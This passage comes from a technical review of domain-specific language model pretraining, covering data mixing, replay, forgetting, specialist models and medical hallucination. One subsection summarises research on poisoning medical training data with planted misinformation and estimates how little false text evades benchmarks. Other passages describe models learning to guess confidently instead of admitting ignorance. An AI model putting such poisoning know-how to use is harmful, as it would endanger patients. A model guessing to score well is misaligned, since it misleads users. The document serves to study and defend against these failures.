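Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the base model. In the German experiment, the weakest model gained 6.7 points after merging and the strongest gained 3.0. In *Medmarks*, the smaller Gemma gained more than the larger one. Jeong and colleagues found that medical models built on Llama 3 won less often after fine-tuning than most of those built on the older Llama 2. They also cite a public leaderboard on which the general 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored a medical version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A specialised model can fall behind just because its base is old, and its developer has to repeat the training whenever a better base appears.

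Prior exposure to the domain text also matters, as it did with ModernBERT, and several widely used general corpora already contain PubMed. By contrast, BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting unseen financial documents was greatest for company filings. These are public, but they are usually PDFs, and the open training sets of the time left them out. The filings were valuable because other models had not learned from them. That kind of advantage can disappear when general corpora add similar text, even if ownership of the text does not change. Academic PDFs, for instance, are now a large part of Dolma 3 Mix.

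How much a model can improve depends partly on the language. A model trained on mostly English medical text may answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in German, so German text can help even when it isn't about medicine. English medical text is a poor substitute for German text. BioMistral, which was trained on English articles, averaged 43.6 on the German exam questions, while a later general version of Mistral 7B averaged 49.7. The gains in German therefore don't show how much the same method would improve an English model.

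Whether a model can use what it has learned depends on how it was trained. Raw articles teach facts and vocabulary, but they contain few examples of someone answering a question briefly and in a required format. This helps explain why several medical models looked weak until researchers fine-tuned them or restricted their output, and why models trained on medical questions or conversations did better from the start. Including these questions and conversations can improve a specialised model considerably, but it also makes it harder to measure how much the pretraining corpus contributed.

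Published comparisons lag behind current models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records of medical research on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. In early 2023, the newest model named in a study was on average about four months old when the study appeared. By the second quarter of 2026, it was about eighteen months old. Models built for biomedicine made up 1.63% of all model mentions, and never more than 2.6% in any quarter. Medical researchers have mostly tested general models, but these counts don't show whether the researchers found specialised ones weaker, harder to obtain or too expensive to run.

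## How much domain text should be added, and when?

A model learns little from a small collection of domain text if that text makes up a tiny share of training. If the share is large, the model reads the same documents many times and begins to overfit. Saving the domain text for the end and training on nothing else also risks making the model forget what it learned earlier. Developers have to choose timing and amount together, because domain text can be repeated far more times before the model overfits when it is mixed with general text.

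### Counting passes

The number of passes over the domain dataset, E = Tδ/D, rises with the length of pretraining (T) and the mixture fraction (δ), and falls with the dataset's size (D). The table gives E for three dataset sizes in a run of 200 billion tokens.

| Domain dataset | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million tokens | 67 | 667 | 3,333 |
| 30 million tokens | 6.7 | 67 | 333 |
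| 300 million tokens | 0.7 | 6.7 | 33 |

The formula also explains why small trial runs can mislead, a problem that *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes. Suppose a developer compares mixtures in runs of 2 billion tokens and uses the winner in a run of 200 billion. At a δ of 5%, the model reads only a third of the 300-million-token dataset in the trial but reads all of it 33 times in the full run, so the trial cannot reveal overfitting. Using a hundredth of the domain text in the trial would keep the number of passes the same as in the full run.

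### How often can a model reread the same text?

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a law to many experiments with repeated text. Up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as an equal amount of new text. After that each pass added less, and eventually performance levelled off. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that the law assumes each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction were 0.95, four passes would be worth 3.7 passes of new text, 33 passes would be worth about 16, and no number of passes could be worth more than 20.

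DatologyAI's researchers and Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, all found that with small datasets, the loss on unseen domain text rises again after too many passes. They also found that the older law does not capture this rise, since under it extra passes can be useless but never harmful.

Scarce domain text can usefully be repeated more times when it is mixed with general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports over 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text included mathematics, scientific papers, German and Swahili. With plenty of general text in the mix, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner but still learned more from the same scarce text.

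The kind of general text may matter too. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) repeated one part of a mixture and used fresh web text for another. The results suggest that fresh text protects against overfitting, possibly more so when its subject is close to that of the repeated text. The paper also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models overfitted more as their total number of parameters grew, so a developer cannot judge the risk from the number used for each token.

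Another defence is weight decay, which makes memorising harder by shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value. They combined it with repeated passes, larger models and averaging the predictions of several models, and estimated that this would need 5.17 times less text than their baseline. On mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued pretraining.

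However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay raises the loss at every compute budget when there is enough text to avoid repetition. A weight decay of 1.0, ten times the best value at low compute, became the best choice at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs with 100 million unique tokens, but only at more than ten times that compute with 400 million. A developer who copies the settings of a large general model will therefore probably use too little weight decay for a small domain dataset.

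### Mixing domain text in from the start

DatologyAI's study, *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested whether developers should hold back a small domain dataset for the end of training. The researchers used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry texts, mathematical proofs, and music, mostly tunes in written notation. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, taking 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens from one of these datasets and the rest from Dolma, a general corpus.

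They then fine-tuned every model on the domain dataset alone. They tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and kept the version with the lowest loss on unseen domain text. This let the models pretrained without domain text make as many passes over it during fine-tuning as were useful.

| Domain | Fall in loss after fine-tuning | Reduction in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
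|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column compares the gain from early mixing with the gain from tripling the size of a model pretrained on general text alone. On proofs, the small model with early mixing did better than the larger one. The differences in loss are small, but accuracy on multiple-choice tests also rose with 2% domain text, by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and up to 4 in music theory.

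The researchers attribute the gain mainly to reduced overfitting. At a δ of 5%, 95% of the tokens in an average batch are general text, which limits how closely the model can fit individual domain documents. Fine-tuning on domain text alone has no such limit. The model pretrained with 5% music had already been trained on the music dataset 33 times, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model being trained on that dataset for the first time.

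Early mixing also reduced forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the models trained with and without domain text predicted general text about equally well. The model trained with domain text was already better at the domain, so fine-tuning had to change it less, and it kept more of its general ability.

The benefit of early mixing shrinks if the general corpus already resembles the domain. To test this, the team pretrained models with 160 million parameters on English and Japanese text and fine-tuned them to translate from English to Japanese. Adding translation examples during pretraining cut the final loss by about 2% when a tenth of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5% when hardly any of it was. A developer whose field is well covered on the web should therefore expect less from early mixing than one with a collection of unusual private records.

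DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies should put their data into pretraining. The comparison with larger models is also limited. The 3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on the same 200 billion general tokens, while Seto and colleagues note that many of the best recent models, including small ones, trained on 4 to 30 trillion. A developer can download one of these for free, with at least 20 times as much general training, and the experiments do not show that a small model with early mixing would beat it.

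### The cost of a specialised model

DatologyAI argues that the choice between pretraining a model and fine-tuning a downloaded one should take into account the cost of running it. Fine-tuning costs less up front because somebody else has paid for the pretraining. DatologyAI's 1-billion-parameter model costs more to pretrain than a 3-billion-parameter model costs to fine-tune, but it is cheaper to run, and the company estimates that the two break even after about a trillion tokens of use.

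A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running the model takes about two. Pretraining a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and running this model in place of the larger one saves 4 × 10⁹ operations per token. The operations saved equal those used in pretraining after 300 billion tokens, so DatologyAI's estimate is more conservative. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a trillion tokens is a billion answers. A popular online service could reach that quickly, but a hospital that generated 100,000 answers a day would need 27 years.

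### When to wait

Early mixing worked less well with smaller datasets. DatologyAI repeated the music experiment with subsets of 3 million and 30 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early mixing helped with every dataset size. By 120 billion tokens, the gains from the small subsets had shrunk, and some had become losses, while the gain from the full dataset kept growing.

With the 30-million-token subset, adding the music late worked better than mixing it in from the start. The researchers took a general model already trained on 180 billion tokens and made music 1% of the last 20 billion. This gave 6.7 passes over the subset, the same number as mixing in 0.1% from the start, so the later timing itself seems to have helped. With the 3-million-token subset, the same procedure took 67 passes, and the model still overfitted. The company's advice to add domain text as early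 as possible therefore suits collections of hundreds of millions of tokens, which is more than many organisations have.

The best mixture also changes with the length of training. In the music experiment, a δ of 10% gave the lowest loss in runs of under 30 billion tokens. Overfitting set in at around 70 billion, or 23 passes. A δ of 5% then did best until about 240 billion tokens, or 40 passes, after which 2% was better. The researchers describe the loss on unseen domain text as the sum of two parts:

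L_test = (A₁Tᵇ¹ + C) + A₂Tᵇ²

The bracketed part is the loss on the domain training text. It falls towards the floor C as T grows because b₁ is negative. The last term is the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on unseen text. It grows because b₂ is positive, but increasingly slowly because b₂ is below 1. A higher δ makes the training loss fall faster and the gap grow faster. After fitting the law to mixtures of up to 5%, the team correctly predicted when the 10% mixture would start to overfit. A developer can similarly use the law to choose a mixture from a few runs that use less compute.

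### Replay

Most developers cannot change how their base model was pretrained, but they can still use replay, which means mixing some general text into the later training. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured how much replay large-scale continued pretraining needs. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, and they found that a model has to return to a higher rate to learn new text well, but that this also makes it forget more of what it learned before.

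In their hardest test, they pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then trained it on 200 billion tokens of mostly German web text. Each replayed Pile token replaced a German one, so total computation stayed the same. Before the German stage, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Replay in the German stage | Final loss on the Pile | Final loss on German |
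|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both collections together | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% prevented about half of the forgetting and barely affected performance on German. Replaying 25% prevented nearly nine tenths of it. The average of the losses on the Pile and German then equalled that of a new model trained on all the data, which takes much more computation. When the second collection was English web text, the loss on the Pile rose by only 0.27 without replay and by 0.06 with 5% replay. An English medical corpus would presumably cause less forgetting than German did, especially since the Pile contains medical papers.

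Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied much smaller domain datasets of 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from 12 sources, including PubMed and American court opinions, and stopped when the loss on unseen domain text was lowest. The loss on general text afterwards followed the law

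L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E

L₀ is the general loss before the domain training, D the number of unique domain tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of replay. The constants A, B, α, β and E differ between domains, and E no longer stands for passes. Forgetting rises with D because a larger dataset supports longer training, which moves the model further from its starting point. It falls as N grows because a larger model has more capacity to fit both kinds of text. Replay has the same effect as multiplying N by 1 + Bp.

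For PubMed abstracts, B is 523 and α is 0.78. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is 6.23, and raising that to the power 0.78 gives about 4.2, so the middle term is divided by 4.2. For the smallest model with 30 million tokens of abstracts, it falls from about 0.29 to 0.07. The same 1% divides the middle term by about 2.7 for court opinions and by 28 for a set of mathematics exercises that is very unlike web text. Replay does not remove E, which is about 0.06 in both biomedical and legal text. E seems to come from raising the learning rate again, which undoes part of the fine adjustment at the end of pretraining.

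Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent most forgetting and barely affects what the model learns about the domain. Their results suggest some caution with small models, though. They estimate that training on scientific papers undid up to 80% of the progress these models had made in pretraining, apparently in runs that already included 1% replay. For the smallest model and the largest dataset, the law gives a rise in general loss of only about 0.2, but loss falls so slowly late in pretraining that even a small rise can cancel a great deal of training.

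### Replay can also help the domain

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve performance on the domain itself. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million were unique domain tokens. The domains were mathematics, program code and instructions with answers. They calculated that fine-tuning without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much domain text to reach the same loss as fine-tuning with the right amount of replay. This factor was highest for instructions and only 1.09 for code, which the general corpus mostly excluded.

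Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replaying general text helps. The first few training steps on a new kind of text are unstable, and replay steadies them slightly. A model trained on only a few examples also fits their accidental features, and general text counteracts this. This resembles DatologyAI's explanation for early mixing, and replay and early mixing partly replace each other. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the domain text into pretraining, replay no longer helped.

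Whether replay can fully replace early mixing depends on the domain. For code, Kotha and Liang got the best result with replay alone, leaving all of the domain text until the end. For mathematics and instructions, replay alone achieved 67% and 46% of the possible gain, respectively, and the rest required domain text in pretraining. On DatologyAI's music dataset, replay shares of 10% and 20% helped, but the model without early mixing still did worse than one with early mixing and no replay.

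The learning rate mattered even more than replay. Kotha and Liang compared ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts training from a finished model, with a single continuous run in which the learning rate drops sharply at the end, while the model is reading the domain text. The continuous run did as well as ordinary fine-tuning would with 2.8 to 9.9 times as much domain text. They therefore ask developers to release models from before this final drop, so that others can add domain text during the drop, when it helps most.

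Replay also improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on two tasks. Accuracy at operating websites rose by up to 4.5 percentage points from 32.9%, and accuracy on a Basque reasoning test rose by up to 2 points. Llama's original training data is not public, so the researchers used similar open datasets for replay. Adding replay without removing any domain text makes training longer. For example, a replay share of 20% requires 25% more steps.

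A replay set cannot cover everything a general model can do. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing one. They create a teacher by training a copy of the model on the domain while penalising it for straying too far from the original. The original model then writes its own answers, and training moves its prediction at each token towards the teacher's. In tests on finance, medicine and law, models trained this way scored 4.8 to 5.0 points higher on general benchmarks than directly fine-tuned ones, and kept much of the improvement in the domain. Model merging, used for the German medical models, is another way to recover general ability without replay.

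### The critical mixture ratio

Developers with larger domain datasets need to know how much domain text they can include before general ability suffers. *CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls this limit the critical mixture ratio. It is the largest share of domain text that lowers the domain loss while keeping the general loss within a small tolerance of its starting value. The general loss, which typically rises at first, must also have begun to fall again before training ends.

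Researchers pretrained models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and program code, then continued for 20 billion tokens on mixtures of general and financial text. Larger models could absorb a greater share of financial text without losing what they already knew. The estimated limit was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters, 34.9% for 940 million, 41.4% for 1.6 billion and 47.8% for 3.1 billion. The smallest model's limit was higher for academic papers, at 36.7%, probably because papers already made up about a tenth of its general corpus and financial text made up less.

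The decimals suggest more precision than the experiment supports, because the researchers tried only a few mixtures, such as a quarter, a third and a half, and fitted curves between them. They measured loss and did not test the models on financial tasks. They also could not use small models to predict the ratio for a large one, which is what a developer would most like to do.

When domain text makes up 30% to 48% of the training mix, over half of the mix is replay, whereas Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% replay. The two results apply to different situations. Bethune and colleagues trained briefly on at most 30 million domain tokens and accepted a small lasting rise in general loss. Gu, Yang and colleagues trained on billions of domain tokens and required the general loss to recover. A hospital adapting a model to its own guidelines is closer to the first situation, and a company training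 on a large financial archive is closer to the second. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying several replay shares in short runs, since the differences between them appear early.

### Splitting one model into specialists

An organisation that wants models for many fields can do the general training once and share it among them. Seto and colleagues sorted DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web crawl, into 16 clusters of similar documents. They trained one model on all the clusters for D tokens, made 16 copies, and trained each copy on its own cluster for D′ tokens. The total is D + 16D′ training tokens, so training every specialist on one more token adds as much to the total as 16 more tokens of general training.

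They first tested the idea on invented phonebooks, each with 80,000 random names and 22-digit numbers. A model with 12.9 million parameters trained on two phonebooks together for part of the training, and then two copies of it each continued on one of the books. Two entirely different books contain nearly 12 million bits in the numbers alone, or about 0.9 bits per parameter, which is close to the storage limits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

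When the two books were identical, more joint training was always better. When they shared half of their entries or none, average accuracy was highest with 20% to 40% of the budget spent on joint training. Beyond that, it fell towards zero because one model could not hold both books accurately. With twice the budget, splitting at the start also gave perfect recall, because each copy had enough time to learn its book without joint training first. Medicine and law resemble partly overlapping phonebooks, since they share a language and much everyday knowledge but few technical facts.

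For real text, the team fitted a law for the loss on one field:

L(N, D, D′) = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D′^α₁ + c·D^α₂) + B·N^−κ

E₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited training and an unlimited model. The third term shrinks with training of either kind, and c and the exponents set how much general tokens count compared with specialised ones. The last term is the penalty for a model of limited size N. E_Δ is the extra loss that a model of limited size keeps if it has to serve every field, no matter how long the general training lasts:

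E_Δ = E_p · 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁) · 1/(1 + (D′/D_s)^γ₂)

Its maximum is E_p, and it fades as the model grows well beyond the size N_s or as specialised training goes well beyond D_s tokens. γ₁ and γ₂ control how quickly it fades. The two fractions express the argument for specialisation, since a developer can overcome competition between fields with either a larger model or more domain training. The law, fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, predicted losses at 2.7 billion with an average error of 0.012.

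According to the law, the best share of the budget for general training falls as the budget grows, but the number of general tokens still rises. For 1.3-billion-parameter models and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the best plan was to use 340 billion (47%) for general training and divide the remaining 380 billion among the specialists, giving each about 24 billion. General training therefore supplied about 93% of the tokens each specialist was trained on.

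The team compared these specialists with a single 1.3-billion-parameter model that used all 720 billion tokens for general training. Perplexity, a measure derived from the loss (lower is better), fell from 5.76 to 4.85 on legal text and from 7.90 to 7.25 on biomedical papers. The average improvement across five fields was 9.3%. On general question answering, split models scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than single models of the same size, and specialists with 2.7 billion parameters slightly outscored a single model with 6.7 billion.

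The organisation then has to store 16 models and send each question to the right one. Very short questions may not contain enough information for the router to choose correctly. The team could retrieve the right document from its first 32 tokens 88% of the time, but from its first 8 tokens only 48% of the time. Keeping just two specialists lowered accuracy by up to 3 points. Each of the larger experiments took over 7,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, though the specialist stages can run separately on smaller groups of machines.

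### Does a field with plenty of text need general text?

The PubMedBERT paper concluded that a field with ample text should start from scratch, without general text. Whether a field has "ample" text depends on the size of the model and the length of training. The biomedical papers used for BioClinical ModernBERT contain 50.7 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would need 140 billion tokens, or fewer than three passes over the papers. That little repetition does little harm. A model trained on 4 trillion tokens, as many small general models now are, would need 79 passes. Biomedicine therefore has ample text for the first model but not for the second, and most other fields have much less text.

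The split-training experiments give the claim some support for small models. Seto and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters, about the size of PubMedBERT, on a total of 200 billion tokens. Specialists that had no general stage did better than a single general model. At 1.3 billion parameters and budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens, specialists without a general stage did much worse than the general model.

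That failure leaves the question open for a developer who wants a single specialist, because the 16 models had to share the budget. Even in the longest of these runs, each received only about 22 billion tokens. Seto and colleagues say that a developer with only one target field should train on its text until it runs out. They also found that specialists benefit from a shared starting model, which a developer can now usually download for free. For a larger generative model, leaving out general text would therefore make sense only if the field had enough text to avoid heavy repetition and the model never had to work outside that field.

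## Do focused corpora reduce false and misleading answers?

A focused corpus can leave out some false statements, and it repeats the facts of its field more often than a broad one does. Both should make a model's answers more accurate. But models also give false answers because they guess when they should express uncertainty, and cleaning or narrowing the corpus does little to reduce this guessing. Specialised training may make a model more misleading for a while, because the model seems to learn an expert's style sooner than an expert's knowledge.

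### Why models give false answers

Some false answers repeat falsehoods in the training text. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, the first well-known test of this. Its questions invite popular misconceptions; one asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. A larger model predicts web text better, including the mistakes people commonly write.

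A model can also give false answers when all its training text is true, because some facts appear too rarely for it to learn. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. A model trained on thousands of biographies has learned the format of birthdays, so it can produce a plausible date for a minor politician whose birthday appeared only once in its training text.

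*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as ordinary classification errors. If a model cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will sometimes generate false ones. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the fact that the problem persists after later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. If a wrong answer cost c points, a guess with probability p of being right would be worth

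p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 point it pays above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3 points above 75%. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

Training on human preferences can also encourage false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained to imitate these ratings then scores a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know", and the language model learns to produce answers that score well.

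Sometimes a model writes something false because a user asked for it, even though it has the right knowledge. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports tests based on 550 common drugs, each with a brand name and a generic name. The models did not reliably resist illogical requests, including requests for medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. More medical text would not have helped in those cases.

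### What the corpus can change

Narrowing a corpus by subject does not by itself remove falsehoods. Suppose the web has 90 accurate pages and 10 inaccurate ones about a drug. A classifier that selects medical pages will keep all 100, so the model will train on the same proportion of inaccurate pages about the drug as before. Selecting by source, such as by keeping only journals and official guidelines, would remove most of the 10. A focused corpus built from web pages, like the German medical one, therefore protects less against false answers than one built from curated sources, unless its filter also selects for accuracy.

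Focus has a more direct effect on how well a model learns rare facts. PubMed abstracts made up 0.5% of BloombergGPT's corpus, and training covered about 80% of the corpus. A finding reported in 20 abstracts would have appeared in training about 16 times. If Bloomberg had used all 569 billion training tokens on those abstracts, the finding would have appeared about 3,200 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, models stored about twice as much information per parameter after 1,000 exposures as after 100, so the extra exposures could matter a great deal.

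This calculation also shows the limit of the approach, since reaching 3,200 exposures would take about 160 passes over the same abstracts, far more than the experiments on overfitting support. More passes also can't teach the model a fact that the corpus doesn't contain. Narrowing the corpus makes facts outside the field rarer, too. A model trained only on cardiology papers would have more gaps in dermatology than a general model, and it would still answer if a user asked about a rash.

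Changing the corpus has less effect on guessing than on other causes of false answers. Researchers write papers about what they found, and reference works leave out what their editors could not establish. These texts may describe uncertainty in a field carefully, but they rarely contain a question followed by the writer admitting they don't know the answer, so such examples have to come from later training.

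### How little false text is enough?

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of false medical text in training data. To simulate an attack, they planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of the work. They then compared models trained on the corrupted data with models trained on the original.

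NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The corrupted models gave more harmful answers than the clean ones but did as well on the usual medical benchmarks, a result that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* also covers.

False text that makes up 0.001% of a corpus, or one token in 100,000, can still be a large share of the text about one subject. Health pages made up 6.5% of the cleaned web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. If one in a thousand of those pages gave accurate information about a particular vaccine, those pages would make up 0.0065% of the corpus. Adding false text about the vaccine equal to 0.001% of the corpus would then make about 13% of the text about it false.

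A similar calculation may explain why the benchmarks did not detect it. If five of an exam's 1,000 questions concern the vaccine, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who wants to detect planted misinformation has to test the subjects an attacker might choose, preferably with open questions, since patients do not ask multiple-choice questions about vaccines.

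These results are a good reason to check sources, because the quality filters described earlier score style and format, and fluent misinformation can pass them. But deliberate misinformation is concentrated on a few claims, whereas ordinary mistakes on the web are scattered and other pages often contradict them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of a general model's false answers come from ordinary mistakes.

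A focused corpus may also be easier to corrupt, because fewer false documents are needed to make up a given share of it. PubMedBERT's corpus has 3.2 billion words in 14 million abstracts, so 0.001% of it is 32,000 words, or about 140 abstracts. The same share might not do the same harm in a different corpus and model, but a few fraudulent research groups could plausibly produce 140 abstracts, and a developer who trusted everything in PubMed would include them.

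### Galactica, a model trained on science

Meta's Galactica (2022) is the best-known attempt to train a large generative model on scientific text instead of web text. The paper contrasts its large, curated corpus of scientific knowledge with the uncurated crawls used to train other models. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a general Google model with 540 billion parameters. Galactica scored 68.2% on recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the GPT-3 version of the time.

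Meta put a demonstration of the model online in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after users showed that it could produce false scientific text that looked authoritative. This is compatible with the benchmark results, because a benchmark question about a well-known equation tests something that appears in many papers. When a user asks for a literature review on an obscure or invented topic, the corpus does not contain that text, but the model has learned the form of a literature review well enough that it can still produce a plausible one.

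Training on scientific text may even have made these answers harder to recognise as false. In a paper, citations, section headings and a measured tone normally indicate that somebody has done the research, but a language model can reproduce these features without it. The episode provides no error rate, so it cannot show whether a web-trained model of the same size would have invented more or less.

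### Medical models on hallucination tests

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median proportion of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. Although Google trained MedGemma specifically for medicine, its results ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

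The Med-HALT benchmark tests both reasoning and memory. In one reasoning test, the model must recognise that none of the listed answers is right. Another checks whether it answers nonsensical medical questions as if they made sense. In one of the memory tests, the model must give the web address of a PubMed abstract it is shown. That address contains an arbitrary identification number, so a model trained on millions of abstracts without their numbers could not have learned it and should decline to answer.

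The comparison does not isolate the effect of medical text. In the first version of the study, the medical models included PMC-LLaMA and two 13-billion-parameter models built on early versions of Llama. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking, which were newer and trained to reason at length. PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated at rates of around 60%, but the old Llama models they were built on might have done the same. As with accuracy, a fair test of medical training would compare each medical model with its base model.

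Kim and colleagues' scoring also limits what the first version can show about guessing. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.25, so by the formula above, a guess is worthwhile whenever the model is more than 20% confident. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so the test still rewards blind guessing.

Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced hallucinations fairly consistently across models. This changed neither the models' parameters nor their training corpora, so some of the false answers must have come from how the models used what they had learned.

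### Sounding expert before knowing more

After adapting general models to German medicine, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues studied how the adaptation proceeds (*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, 2026). They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They saved each model at 18 points during training and, as in the earlier study, merged each saved version with the original.

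They measured two things at every point. Multiple-choice exam questions tested factual knowledge. For the quality of written answers, the models responded to 216 medical prompts, and GPT-5-mini chose between the adapted model's response and the original's. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's progress on each measure:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score and A is the level at which the score settles. A smaller τ means faster progress. The score makes 90% of its total gain after τ × ln 10 tokens, or about 2.3τ.

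Judged answer quality reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. To see what had improved early, the team had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers separately for five qualities. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept improving and closely followed the exam results. The change in how often each token appeared in a model's answers, which can be measured without a judge, reached 90% after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. The models apparently picked up the vocabulary of German medicine well before they finished learning the facts.

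The size of the delay is uncertain. For two of the eight models, exam accuracy followed the fitted curve too poorly to give a reliable estimate. In five of the other six, answer quality levelled off before exam accuracy, but the intervals are wide. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, needed an estimated 6.3 billion tokens to reach 90% of its gain in exam accuracy, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 13.7 billion, which extends beyond the size of the training corpus. Across the six models, the difference between the two measures had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Doll and colleagues therefore call the delay a consistent tendency and do not claim a precise ratio.

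No doctor assessed the answers, but the team did test the models on a German version of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. After the full training, only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals, the two with the clearest gains on exam questions. The test had just 180 prompts, mostly machine-translated, so its results are noisy, but they give little support to the larger improvements in the judge model's ratings.

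A hospital might stop training a model after 2 billion tokens because the judged quality of its answers has stopped rising. The model would then write like a German medical text but have learned only part of the available knowledge, and the hospital's doctors could reasonably mistake its vocabulary for competence. A developer can reduce this risk by tracking factual accuracy separately, and Doll and colleagues recommend adding retrieval when factual precision matters most.

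### How often do general models guess?

Guessing rates vary enormously even among models that nobody trained for a single field. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent evaluation firm, asks factual questions about business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

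The rate is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as the highest setting available for that model. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Companies define their own settings, so "max" and "high" are not equivalent.

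The effort setting can change the result. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's later model, had a rate of 4% at medium effort, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives its rate at high effort as 11%. Both figures come from the same model and pretraining corpus. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunities to settle on a plausible answer, though the published results don't establish the cause.

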